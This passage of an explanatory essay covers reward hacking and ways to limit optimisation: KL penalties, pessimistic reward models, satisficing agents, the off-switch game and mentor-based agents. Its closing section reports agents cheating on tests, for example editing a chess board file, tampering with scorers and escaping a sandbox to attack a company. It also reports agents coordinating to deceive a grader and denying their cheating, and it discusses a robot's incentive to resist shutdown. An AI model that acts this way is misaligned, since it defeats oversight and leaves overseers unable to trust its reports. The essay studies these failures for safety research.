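The chi-squared divergence is about 100 for the robot that exploits the clock and one third for best-of-2. A chi-squared penalty would therefore do far more to discourage the exploit. In Bakshi and Bose's ordinary planning tasks, however, the two penalties gave similar results when they moved the planner equally far. The advantage may therefore appear only with extreme errors.

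Making the KL penalty stronger reduces reward hacking but also limits useful improvement. At β = 0.01 the courier behaves almost exactly like a human courier on ordinary routes, but would still use the clock fault about 2% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses this problem for proxies whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough to ignore. Capping the score can reduce the danger, for example by counting any delivery faster than 15 minutes as taking 15 minutes.

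KL divergence does limit the loss of average quality if the true reward has a fixed range. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses an inequality under which the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(KL/2). With a divergence of 0.08, the average can fall by at most 0.2. But the probability of a disaster could rise from one in a million to one in a hundred while the average stayed well within that limit.

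Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object more broadly in *MONA* that distance from the original model has no direct connection with danger. An unusual turn of phrase may be far from the original model's behaviour but harmless, while a dangerous command may be quite common. They add that the right penalty is hard to choose when the overseer cannot detect reward hacking, and that choosing q for a quantilizer poses a similar problem.

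One of their experiments shows why. A language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward was high, but the program did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. A developer who saw only the measured reward would have had no reason to strengthen the penalty.

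Farquhar and colleagues instead weakened the optimisation by rewarding each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of where it will lead, but not for what later happens. The model then had no incentive to write easy tests that would benefit it later, and its programs did better on the thorough tests. The method does not prevent a hack that takes only one step.

### A more cautious reward model

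Another approach is to correct the scores and leave the optimiser at full strength. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly run best-of-64 against it. They then adjust the reward model to score the winning answers lower relative to ordinary answers, while still requiring it to predict the human preferences in its training data. This lowers high scores that the data does not support.

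They trained a language model with one billion parameters to summarise texts, using each reward model with and without a KL penalty. The table shows how often a judge, itself a language model, preferred the summaries to human ones:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model led to very poor summaries, so weaker optimisation clearly helped there. The pessimistic model did not need the penalty and did slightly worse with it. Its best result is 0.6 points above that of the ordinary model with a penalty, a difference too small to matter. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic model without a penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for the ordinary model with one.

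These results suggest that a penalty can exclude good behaviour just because it is unfamiliar. The pessimistic model's best summaries had a KL divergence of 114 from the starting model, about ten times the divergence with the penalty. At that distance, the starting model's behaviour offers almost no protection, and safety depends on whether the reward model lowered the right scores.

Bakshi and Bose tried a simpler form of caution, training five reward models and subtracting a penalty wherever they disagreed. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, this raised the return of a hard search from 504 to 801. With human labels it barely helped, because the five models were trained on the same labels and made the same mistakes. Their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Collecting better data helped more. When half of the 500 labels compared the planner's own attempts,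 the search with the penalty reached 975, above the copied policy's 898.

### Where the best strength lies

An intermediate optimisation strength is best when the proxy ranks typical outputs correctly but the highest-scoring ones wrongly. Khalaf and colleagues show that the true reward under soft selection stops rising when its covariance with the proxy score among the selected answers reaches zero. Bakshi and Bose prove the same for their planner. In their experiments, the true return for the running and hopping robots rose with a little search, then fell with more. On the plate task and the drawer task with 500 labels, it fell from the start, so the best strength was zero. On the window task, it kept rising as search increased.

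Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem under which, as optimisation increases, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This is too strong without some condition on how the true reward varies with the proxy score. Suppose the only good answers are those between the 50th and 70th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 1%. Best-of-2 then returns a good answer 26% of the time, best-of-10 only 12%, and best-of-100 63%. A developer who stops at the first peak may therefore miss a higher one, but continuing past a dip doesn't guarantee that quality will recover.

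To find the peak, a designer needs true scores for outputs like those the system will select. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method requires a sample of these scores, which could come from a more expensive judge. The sample has to cover outputs selected at the optimisation strength the designer intends to use, because the proxy may be accurate for typical outputs but wrong for those the system selects.

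Such a sample can show which optimisation strength gives the best ordinary quality, but it provides little information about rare disasters. The strength that looks best on the sample may therefore be too high, and the designer has to cap optimisation, for example by using best-of-n with a small n and a base model whose rate of disasters is already low.

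## Can an agent aim for a target range instead of a maximum?

An agent can aim for a target range instead of a maximum, and in a small environment that it can predict correctly, it can guarantee an average result within that range. But the guarantee covers only the average, so the agent may still take extreme actions to achieve it unless its designers add other safeguards.

SatisfIA, a research project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents of this kind. Its call for collaborators, *SatisfIA*, gives the example of an AI butler that makes tea within these limits:

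- volume: 100 to 150 ml
- temperature: 70 to 80°C
- time: at most 10 minutes
- cost: at most $1
- probability of success: at least 95%

The project calls such ranges aspirations. Simon's aspiration level is a minimum for something the chooser wants more of. The project's aspirations can also have an upper limit, and they can apply to quantities that nobody wants to increase indefinitely, such as the temperature of tea. With an upper limit, Armstrong's argument about self-modification no longer applies directly, because a maximiser would exceed it. The agent might still cause other agents to maximise something, a problem the project has set aside for now.

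SatisfIA also presents ranges as a response to Goodhart's law, and they solve part of the problem. A maximiser looks for the highest reading a thermometer can give, which may come from a fault in the thermometer. A butler that aims for 75°C can usually get that reading by making warm tea, but the range doesn't stop it from warming the thermometer instead and leaving the tea cold.

### Meeting a target on average

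In the simplest case there is one quantity and one target value. Suppose the butler should bring home 5 apples on average, and it can buy either a bag of 2 or a crate of 10. If it buys the crate with probability p, the average is

2(1 − p) + 10p = 5,

so p = 3/8. This may suit a household that sends the butler out every week and can store apples, because the differences even out.

Most tasks take several steps, so the agent has to know which expected totals it can still reach from each situation. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the agent calculates this by working backwards from the end of the task. When the target involves only one quantity, the agent finds the highest and lowest expected totals that any plan could achieve. It can then achieve any expected total between them by randomising between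 the two extreme plans.

The project's basic algorithm avoids using those extreme plans throughout. In each state, the agent does the following:

1. It gives each action a target. This is the current target if the action leaves it feasible, and otherwise the nearest feasible value.
2. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current target and one whose target is at or above it.
3. It chooses between the two with probabilities that make their average equal to the current target.
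4. It acts, observes the new state and adjusts the target. If the action's target was a quarter of the way up the action's feasible range, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's range.

For example, suppose the butler's target is 2.5 apples on average, and the market sells apples in packs of three, of which the butler can buy one or two. If it walks, it always arrives before closing time, so its feasible range is 3 to 6 apples. The bus arrives before closing time on two days out of three, so taking it gives an average of 2 to 4 apples. Staying at home yields no apples.

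The butler could walk and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. It could also take the bus every time. The target of 2.5 apples is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, the range of averages for the bus. If the bus arrives in time, the range becomes 3 to 6, and the new target is a quarter of the way along it, at 3.75. The butler then buys two packs with probability 1/4, and otherwise one. The bus arrives in time on 2/3 of trips, so the average over all trips is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

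Rescaling sets the targets for lucky and unlucky outcomes together, so that they average out. Subtracting past gains from the target might seem simpler, but an agent with a target of 10 that gained 15 by luck would then have to lose 5. If it couldn't, its average over many runs would be too high.

The algorithm provably meets any feasible target if the agent's model is correct, the number of states is finite and the agent never returns to an earlier state. A similar proof covers a target range, which may shrink as the agent passes it from state to state. An agent whose range initially extends up to the highest achievable average is a kind of satisficer, but Dima and colleagues point out that the range can later shrink to exclude the maximum. The agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer.

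### Several quantities at once

Dima and colleagues extend the method to any number of quantities. In one of their examples, the agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the quantities into a single score, so any trade-off between them has to be part of the target.

The feasible averages form a polygon when there are two quantities, and a solid that can have a great many corners when there are more. The algorithm replaces this shape with a simpler one inside it that has d + 1 corners for d quantities, such as a triangle for two or a tetrahedron for three. Each of these corners is the average result of one fixed reference plan.

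In each state the agent chooses one candidate action freely and one more in the direction of each corner. It gives every candidate a shifted copy of the target region, shrunk if necessary to fit what is feasible after that action. It then finds probabilities that put the average in the original region while making the free choice as likely as possible. In the apple example, if the free choice is the crate, the agent has to balance it with the bag, and the crate gets a probability of 3/8.

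The preparation time is proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. After that, the time per decision is proportional to the number of actions and does not depend on the number of states. For targets of the simplest shape, the upper bound on the time per decision grows with the fourth power of the number of quantities, so doubling that number multiplies the bound by 16.

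The tea task has five quantities and needs six reference plans. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable plans. A rough argument gives an average of 2d + 1 attempts for d quantities, or 11 for the tea task, and tests on random decision trees also suggested linear growth. The number of states is a more serious obstacle, since a kitchen with 30 objects, each in one of two possible places, has about a billion states.

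### An average can hide extremes

The household that wants 5 apples gets either 2 or 10. Even if the butler could buy 5 loose apples, mixing bags and crates would satisfy the guarantee just as well. A stolen crate would also count as 10 apples. With other quantities, the extremes could be disastrous. For example, an agent that had to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could, in principle, randomise between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

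Designers can fix part of this by changing what the agent counts. If a cup of tea counts as 1 when between 70 and 80°C and as 0 otherwise, an average of at least 0.95 means at most 5% of cups fall outside the range. Dima and colleagues show how to set limits on the probabilities of several desirable and undesirable events this way. Designers still have to list the events, and nothing limits how hot the cups outside the range may be.

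The project therefore uses the agent's freedom of choice to apply separate safety criteria. Its first attempts at simple ones failed. In one example, an agent can gather or eat up to six apples a day and should have 14 after a week. Two apples a day would be enough. The project tried two rules for avoiding extremes:

| Rule | Apples gathered on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Keep the target near the middle of what is feasible | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
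| Keep each day's harvest small | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |

Each rule leads to two days of maximum effort because it covers only one day at a time. Criteria that extend to the end of the task are more useful.

Disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to, or if it malfunctioned. It is the entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, of the most unpredictable course of events the agent could cause:

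H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)), summed over all actions a,

where H(s, a) is the unpredictability that remains possible after action a, including any chance in the environment. If every action has one certain result and different actions lead to different states, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of possible futures. A butler with two choices at each of three steps has 8 futures and a score of 2.1. With ten choices at each step it has 1,000 futures and a score of 6.9. An agent that prefers low scores will tend to avoid gaining access to things it doesn't need.

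This criterion counts futures but ignores how bad they are. A drawer of spoons that the butler can arrange in 1,000 ways scores higher than a switch with two possible outcomes, one of which is that the house burns down. Thorstad's Dreamland example shows the same weakness in arguments that measure power by counting states.

Another criterion uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people. Suppose human shoppers buy five loose apples 95% of the time, the bag 4% and the crate 1%. An agent that always buys five loose apples has a divergence of 0.05, while one that mixes bags and crates to average five apples has a divergence of 3.1. This criterion has the same weaknesses as the KL penalties used to train language models.

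Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria, since a safety measure can be wrong just as any other objective can. Their agent chooses actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. They argue that a random action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. This is doubtful when most ways of meeting the target are harmful, as Turner and Tadepalli's results on random satisficers suggest. Members of the project have acknowledged the problem.

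The criteria also cannot override the target. If only the bag and the crate are for sale, the agent must buy the crate with probability 3/8, however badly the crate scores. A target range of 3 to 5 apples would let it reduce that probability to 1/8.

### Learning to hit a target

The planning algorithm requires a complete model of the environment. The project's researchers first tried to train agents from experience with versions of Q-learning, a method that estimates the expected future total for each action in each state. An ordinary Q-learning agent then picks the action with the highest estimate.

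One version aimed, in every state, for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest, so λ = 0 meant minimising and λ = 1 meant maximising. In bandit problems the average result rose in proportion to λ, but in tasks where actions affect later states, designers could not predict the result from λ. In one small example the total was 20λ², so λ = 0.5 gave 5 instead of the 10 that proportional scaling would give.

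A later version started from a target total and rescaled it at each step, as the planner does. It showed promise in bandit problems but worked less well than hoped in more complex settings. The main reason seems to be that an agent with a target needs accurate value estimates, while a maximiser only needs to know which action is best. Suppose two actions are actually worth 2 and 10, but the agent has so far learned values of 1 and 5. A maximiser correctly picks the second action. An agent with a target of 5 also picks it every time, and gets twice its target. An agent that underestimates what it can achieve may therefore behave exactly like a maximiser.

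During training, early estimates were too low, so agents began each episode with the highest-scoring actions and overshot, then learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode to compensate. The method learned three sets of estimates that depended on one another and on the agent's behaviour, which made training less stable. Learning the upper and lower estimates separately helped in a bandit problem and a boat-racing task after a million steps, but the agent still did poorly in an empty room where it only had to reach the exit. Dima and colleagues later reported preliminary signs that learning is workable with a single quantity.

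### Bandits with a threshold

Satisficing bandits are a simpler problem with stronger results. The learner accepts any option whose average reward is at least a threshold S, with no upper limit, so this is satisficing in the ordinary sense. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, 2023) measures failure by satisficing regret, which adds up the shortfall below S each time the learner chooses an unsatisfactory option, and rewards above S do not offset earlier shortfalls.

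The SAT-UCB algorithm chooses any option whose observed average reward is at least the target S. If there is none, it picks at random among the options that could still plausibly reach S, given how few times it has tried them. If no option seems able to reach S, it switches to UCB1, a standard method for finding the best option.

If some option is better than S, the expected satisficing regret never exceeds a fixed number, however long the learner continues. The bound is

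Σ (Δ + 2/Δ + 7Δ/Δ\*²),

where the sum covers the unsatisfactory options, Δ is how far each falls below S, and Δ\* is how far the best option exceeds S. With a threshold of 0.5 and two options worth 0.4 and 0.6, the bound is about 90, so the learner chooses the worse option about 900 times at most on average. If the better option is worth 0.9, the bound falls to about 24. An ordinary bandit method keeps returning to bad options in case one of them is the best, so its satisficing regret grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

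Earlier researchers had claimed that logarithmic growth was unavoidable for satisficing too. Michel and colleagues found the mistake in the proof, which relied on a result about finding every option above the threshold, when a satisficer needs to find only one.

Other researchers have extended the result. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) introduces SELECT, an algorithm that uses an ordinary bandit method to propose a candidate, then tests it and starts again if the evidence no longer supports it. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner) covers problems in which actions change the state. The guarantee may fail if the options change over time, according to the survey of earlier work in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026).

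Feng and colleagues add limited resources, such as a shop's stock or a cloud service's computing budget. Their algorithm holds some of these resources in reserve, because even acceptable choices can use them up early through bad luck. They also count a random mixture of options as satisfactory if its average reaches the threshold, which brings back the problem with the apples. If two options are worth 0.2 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, choosing the better one with probability 3/8 gives zero regret, although most individual choices fall short. Under Michel and colleagues' measure, the same mixture adds about 0.19 to the regret each round on average.

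### When nothing reaches the threshold

If no option meets the threshold, satisficing regret grows by at least a fixed amount each round for any algorithm. SAT-UCB then falls back on UCB1 to do as well as possible, so its ordinary regret, measured against the best option, grows only logarithmically.

A learner without such a fallback may never settle. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study a rule called risk-sensitive satisficing, which gives each option i the value

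(share of past trials spent on i) × (average reward from i − S)

and picks the highest. Suppose S is 0.5, and the learner has spent 80% of its trials on option A and 20% on B. If their averages are 0.6 and 0.7, A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.04, so the learner stays with the familiar option. If their averages are 0.45 and 0.35, A scores −0.04 and B scores −0.03, so the learner tries B, even though B has done worse.

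Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options. When the threshold was halfway between the best and second-best options, the rule had lower ordinary regret than SAT-UCB+, a variant of SAT-UCB that does better in experiments but has no proven guarantee. An earlier proof shows that the rule's regret stays finite with this threshold. But only the best option passes this threshold, so satisficing here is the same as optimising. Setting the threshold also requires knowing roughly how good the best two options are.

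With an unreachable threshold of 1, the rule kept exploring and its regret grew linearly. Shinriki and colleagues then let the learner lower its threshold towards the best average it had observed, much as Simon's choosers lower their aspiration levels. The adjusted rule had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, but the proof for a fixed threshold does not cover it.

An unreachable threshold could also be dangerous outside a simulation. A courier that never meets its delivery target would keep trying methods it has rarely used, which may include throwing parcels over fences. SatisfIA's planner calculates the feasible range before it acts, so it can detect an unreachable target, but only if its model is correct.

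### Large models

None of this research reports a test on a large language model. SatisfIA's planning design would not transfer directly, because it assumes that programmers write the decision procedure and keep it separate from what the agent has learned about the world. A language model combines the two in one network. Developers could use a language model only to predict the results of actions and have a separate program choose the action, but the guarantee about the average would then hold only if the predictions were accurate.

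## When should an agent stop and ask a person?

An agent should stop and ask a person when the answer could change its choice and the expected improvement outweighs the delay. To recognise such moments, it has to allow that its goal may be wrong. Tests of agents in use show that many cheat instead of stopping.

### Why Russell turned to uncertain objectives

Bounded optimality takes the objective as given, but Stuart Russell's book on controlling AI, *Human Compatible* (2019), is about machines that do not know exactly what their objective is. Russell discussed both ideas in an interview on The Gradient's podcast.

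In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three principles to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. Under these principles, the machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Satisficing would leave the standard model's main assumption in place. A courier that must arrive within 35 minutes assumes that only time matters, just like one that must arrive as soon as possible. If the owner shouts at either courier to stop, it has no reason to treat the shout as information about its goal. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. One cup of coffee is already a modest target, so lowering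 the target would not solve the problem.

### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell made this idea precise in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot considering an action can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is the same as the person's, but only the person knows how good the action is.

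Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person will allow it only if it is good:

- act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- switch off: 0
- wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because it avoids a loss of 10 in the 40% of cases where the action is bad. This gives the robot an incentive to keep its switch working, even without a reward for obedience.

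The gain of 4 is a value of computation, before subtracting the loss from delay. The robot should ask if waiting for an answer loses 1, but act without asking if waiting loses 5. Here a person does the computing. A planner's own computations usually predict what an action will lead to, but the robot also learns from the person's answer whether that result is good.

### When the incentive disappears

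The robot gains less from waiting as it becomes more confident or as the person makes more mistakes. If the robot believes the action is good with probability p, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1). The gain from waiting instead of acting is therefore

10 × (1 − p − e).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time |
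|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. That is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. But a courier robot can also be certain because its designer wrote an objective that counts only minutes. Such a robot gains nothing by waiting, however wrong its objective is, so the incentive to wait disappears when people most need the switch.

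The person may also lack information that the robot has. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait. Suppose half of the robot's jobs are safe and worth 2, and the other half are risky, worth +10 or −10 with equal chance. Only the robot can tell the two kinds apart. A person who knows nothing about any particular job does best to approve them all, so the robot loses nothing by always waiting. Suppose the person then gets a report that labels each job good or bad, correctly for risky jobs but at random for safe ones. The person will follow the report and block half the safe jobs, so the robot does better to do the safe jobs without asking.

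Nayebi's remedy is to reward deference directly. The agent has five separate objectives: waiting for the person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. They are weighted so that the task can never outweigh the safety objectives. If the task is worth between −10 and 10, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet the conditions of Nayebi's theorem. Under the first objective, waiting earns 86 more points than acting, while the task can make a difference of at most 20, so the best policy is always to wait, even if the agent is certain.

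This makes the agent obedient, but not necessarily useful, since Nayebi proves that the two properties are independent. The guarantee that people benefit on average assumes a vigilant person who stops every action that looks worse than switching the agent off. An agent that asks about everything makes such vigilance harder, because someone who has to approve hundreds of actions an hour will probably stop reading the requests.

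### Handing control to a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that asks for help only when its prospects look poor. It has one or more mentors, which can be human operators or trusted programs. A mentor has to know a safe thing to do next, but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous plan. This role is easier than judging the robot's proposals in the off-switch game.

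The agent learns from experience and maximises its expected reward. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it allow for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After many good rewards, the agent is confident that familiar behaviour will keep producing them, but it can't be as confident about anything new.

Suppose L is 100, a familiar plan is worth 0.8, and a new plan would be worth 1 if nothing went wrong. If the agent sees a 0.5% chance that the new plan leads to −100 from then on, that plan is worth only 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so the agent stays with the familiar one. The "handcuffs" are golden because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose.

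A mentor takes over when the value of the agent's best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is 100, this happens when even the best plan carries about a 2% chance of disaster. Mentors also take over at random times, so the agent can learn from strategies it would not have tried.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all the time. The number of steps at which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the length of the run. A run a thousand times as long would have roughly a hundred times as many such steps. They assume that the agent's set of possible worlds includes the real one and that real rewards are never negative.

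The random takeovers become rarer only slowly. In the theorem, the chance that one begins at step t is t^(−1/3), and its length grows with the logarithm of t. If the agent values each reward 1% less than the one before, a mentor would be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 4% around step one trillion, by these formulas. A human mentor could hardly take over for so many steps if the agent is fast.

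The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before and that a short computer program could detect. The agent's own optimising never causes such an event before a mentor has. One example might be a parcel flying over a fence. The agent considers every world that a program could describe and gives simple ones more weight. In one fairly simple world, everything goes as usual until the first parcel flies over a fence, after which every reward is −L. The agent can't rule that world out, because it fits all the agent's experience.

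The theorem no longer covers throwing once a mentor has thrown a parcel without disaster. It also may not cover a harm that only a long program could detect. A larger L makes the agent more cautious, but one term in the performance bound grows with the cube of L, so the agent may take much longer to match its mentors.

No computer can run this agent, a variant of the idealised agent AIXI, because no general method can determine which of the programs describing possible worlds will ever produce a prediction. The proofs describe the kind of unlimited reasoner that bounded optimality was supposed to replace, and they don't automatically apply to the computable approximations of AIXI that researchers have built. A trained network might estimate a high value in an unfamiliar situation because it has no relevant experience, and then the mentor would never take over.

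### What agents in use do when they are blocked

Developers mostly rely on training and written rules to make language-model agents stop and ask. OpenAI (2025) tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. The code forbids them to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct*). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so it is too early to know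 whether models will follow it.

A task with no honest solution shows most clearly whether a model will accept failure. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes such a test, in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 could have lost or said it couldn't win, but it hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and won no games fairly. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs.

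Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and some newer ones cheat much less. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Faisal reports:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
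| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. A low rate doesn't show that an agent asks for help, because an agent counts as honest whether it finishes properly, gives up silently or reports a problem.

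Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't stop it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even so, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test system.

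Agents have also worked around technical barriers. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that tried other commands when certain GitHub actions were blocked. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

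Even an explicit refusal may not stop an agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid varied only the label on a teammate's cheat, nearly all agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In the off-switch game, the robot takes a refusal to mean that the action is bad, but many of these agents did not treat refusals that way.

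Asking a person also depends on the agent's honesty, since the person can't judge a plan that the agent misdescribes. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The way developers reward agents is probably part of the cause. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a pass and 0 for anything else, and catches one cheat in five. On a task that the agent can't finish properly, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and reporting the problem earns nothing. If an honest report earned 0.3 points, a caught cheat would have to lose more than 2.5 points before reporting became the better choice. With that credit for reporting, though, the agent would give up on any task it had less than a 30% chance of finishing.

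### A signal that the goal is in doubt

Under the classical stopping rules, an agent stops when it has little left to gain. An agent that can't finish its task properly still has a full score to gain, and cheating may be the quickest way to get it, so under these rules it should carry on.

To stop and ask a person, an agent needs evidence about whether it is pursuing the right goal, as well as evidence about how to reach it. A locked garden gate could provide evidence about the goal to a courier agent that is unsure what people want, because the lock suggests that the owner may not want anyone to cross the garden. A courier agent that counts only minutes would treat the same lock as just a delay.

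Suppose the courier begins 95% sure that the owner doesn't mind. Owners who don't mind lock the gate 5% of the time, and those who do mind lock it 60% of the time. After finding the gate locked, the courier's confidence should be

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 61%.

If crossing is worth +10 when the owner doesn't mind and −10 otherwise, the lock raises the gain from asking from 0.5 to 3.9. If the delay from asking reduces the value by 1, the courier should ring the bell when the garden is locked, but cross without asking when it is unlocked.

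The calculation works only if the designers give the courier some initial doubt and a reasonable idea of what a lock means. If they set its starting confidence at 100%, finding the lock would not lower that confidence, and the courier would look for a way over the gate.
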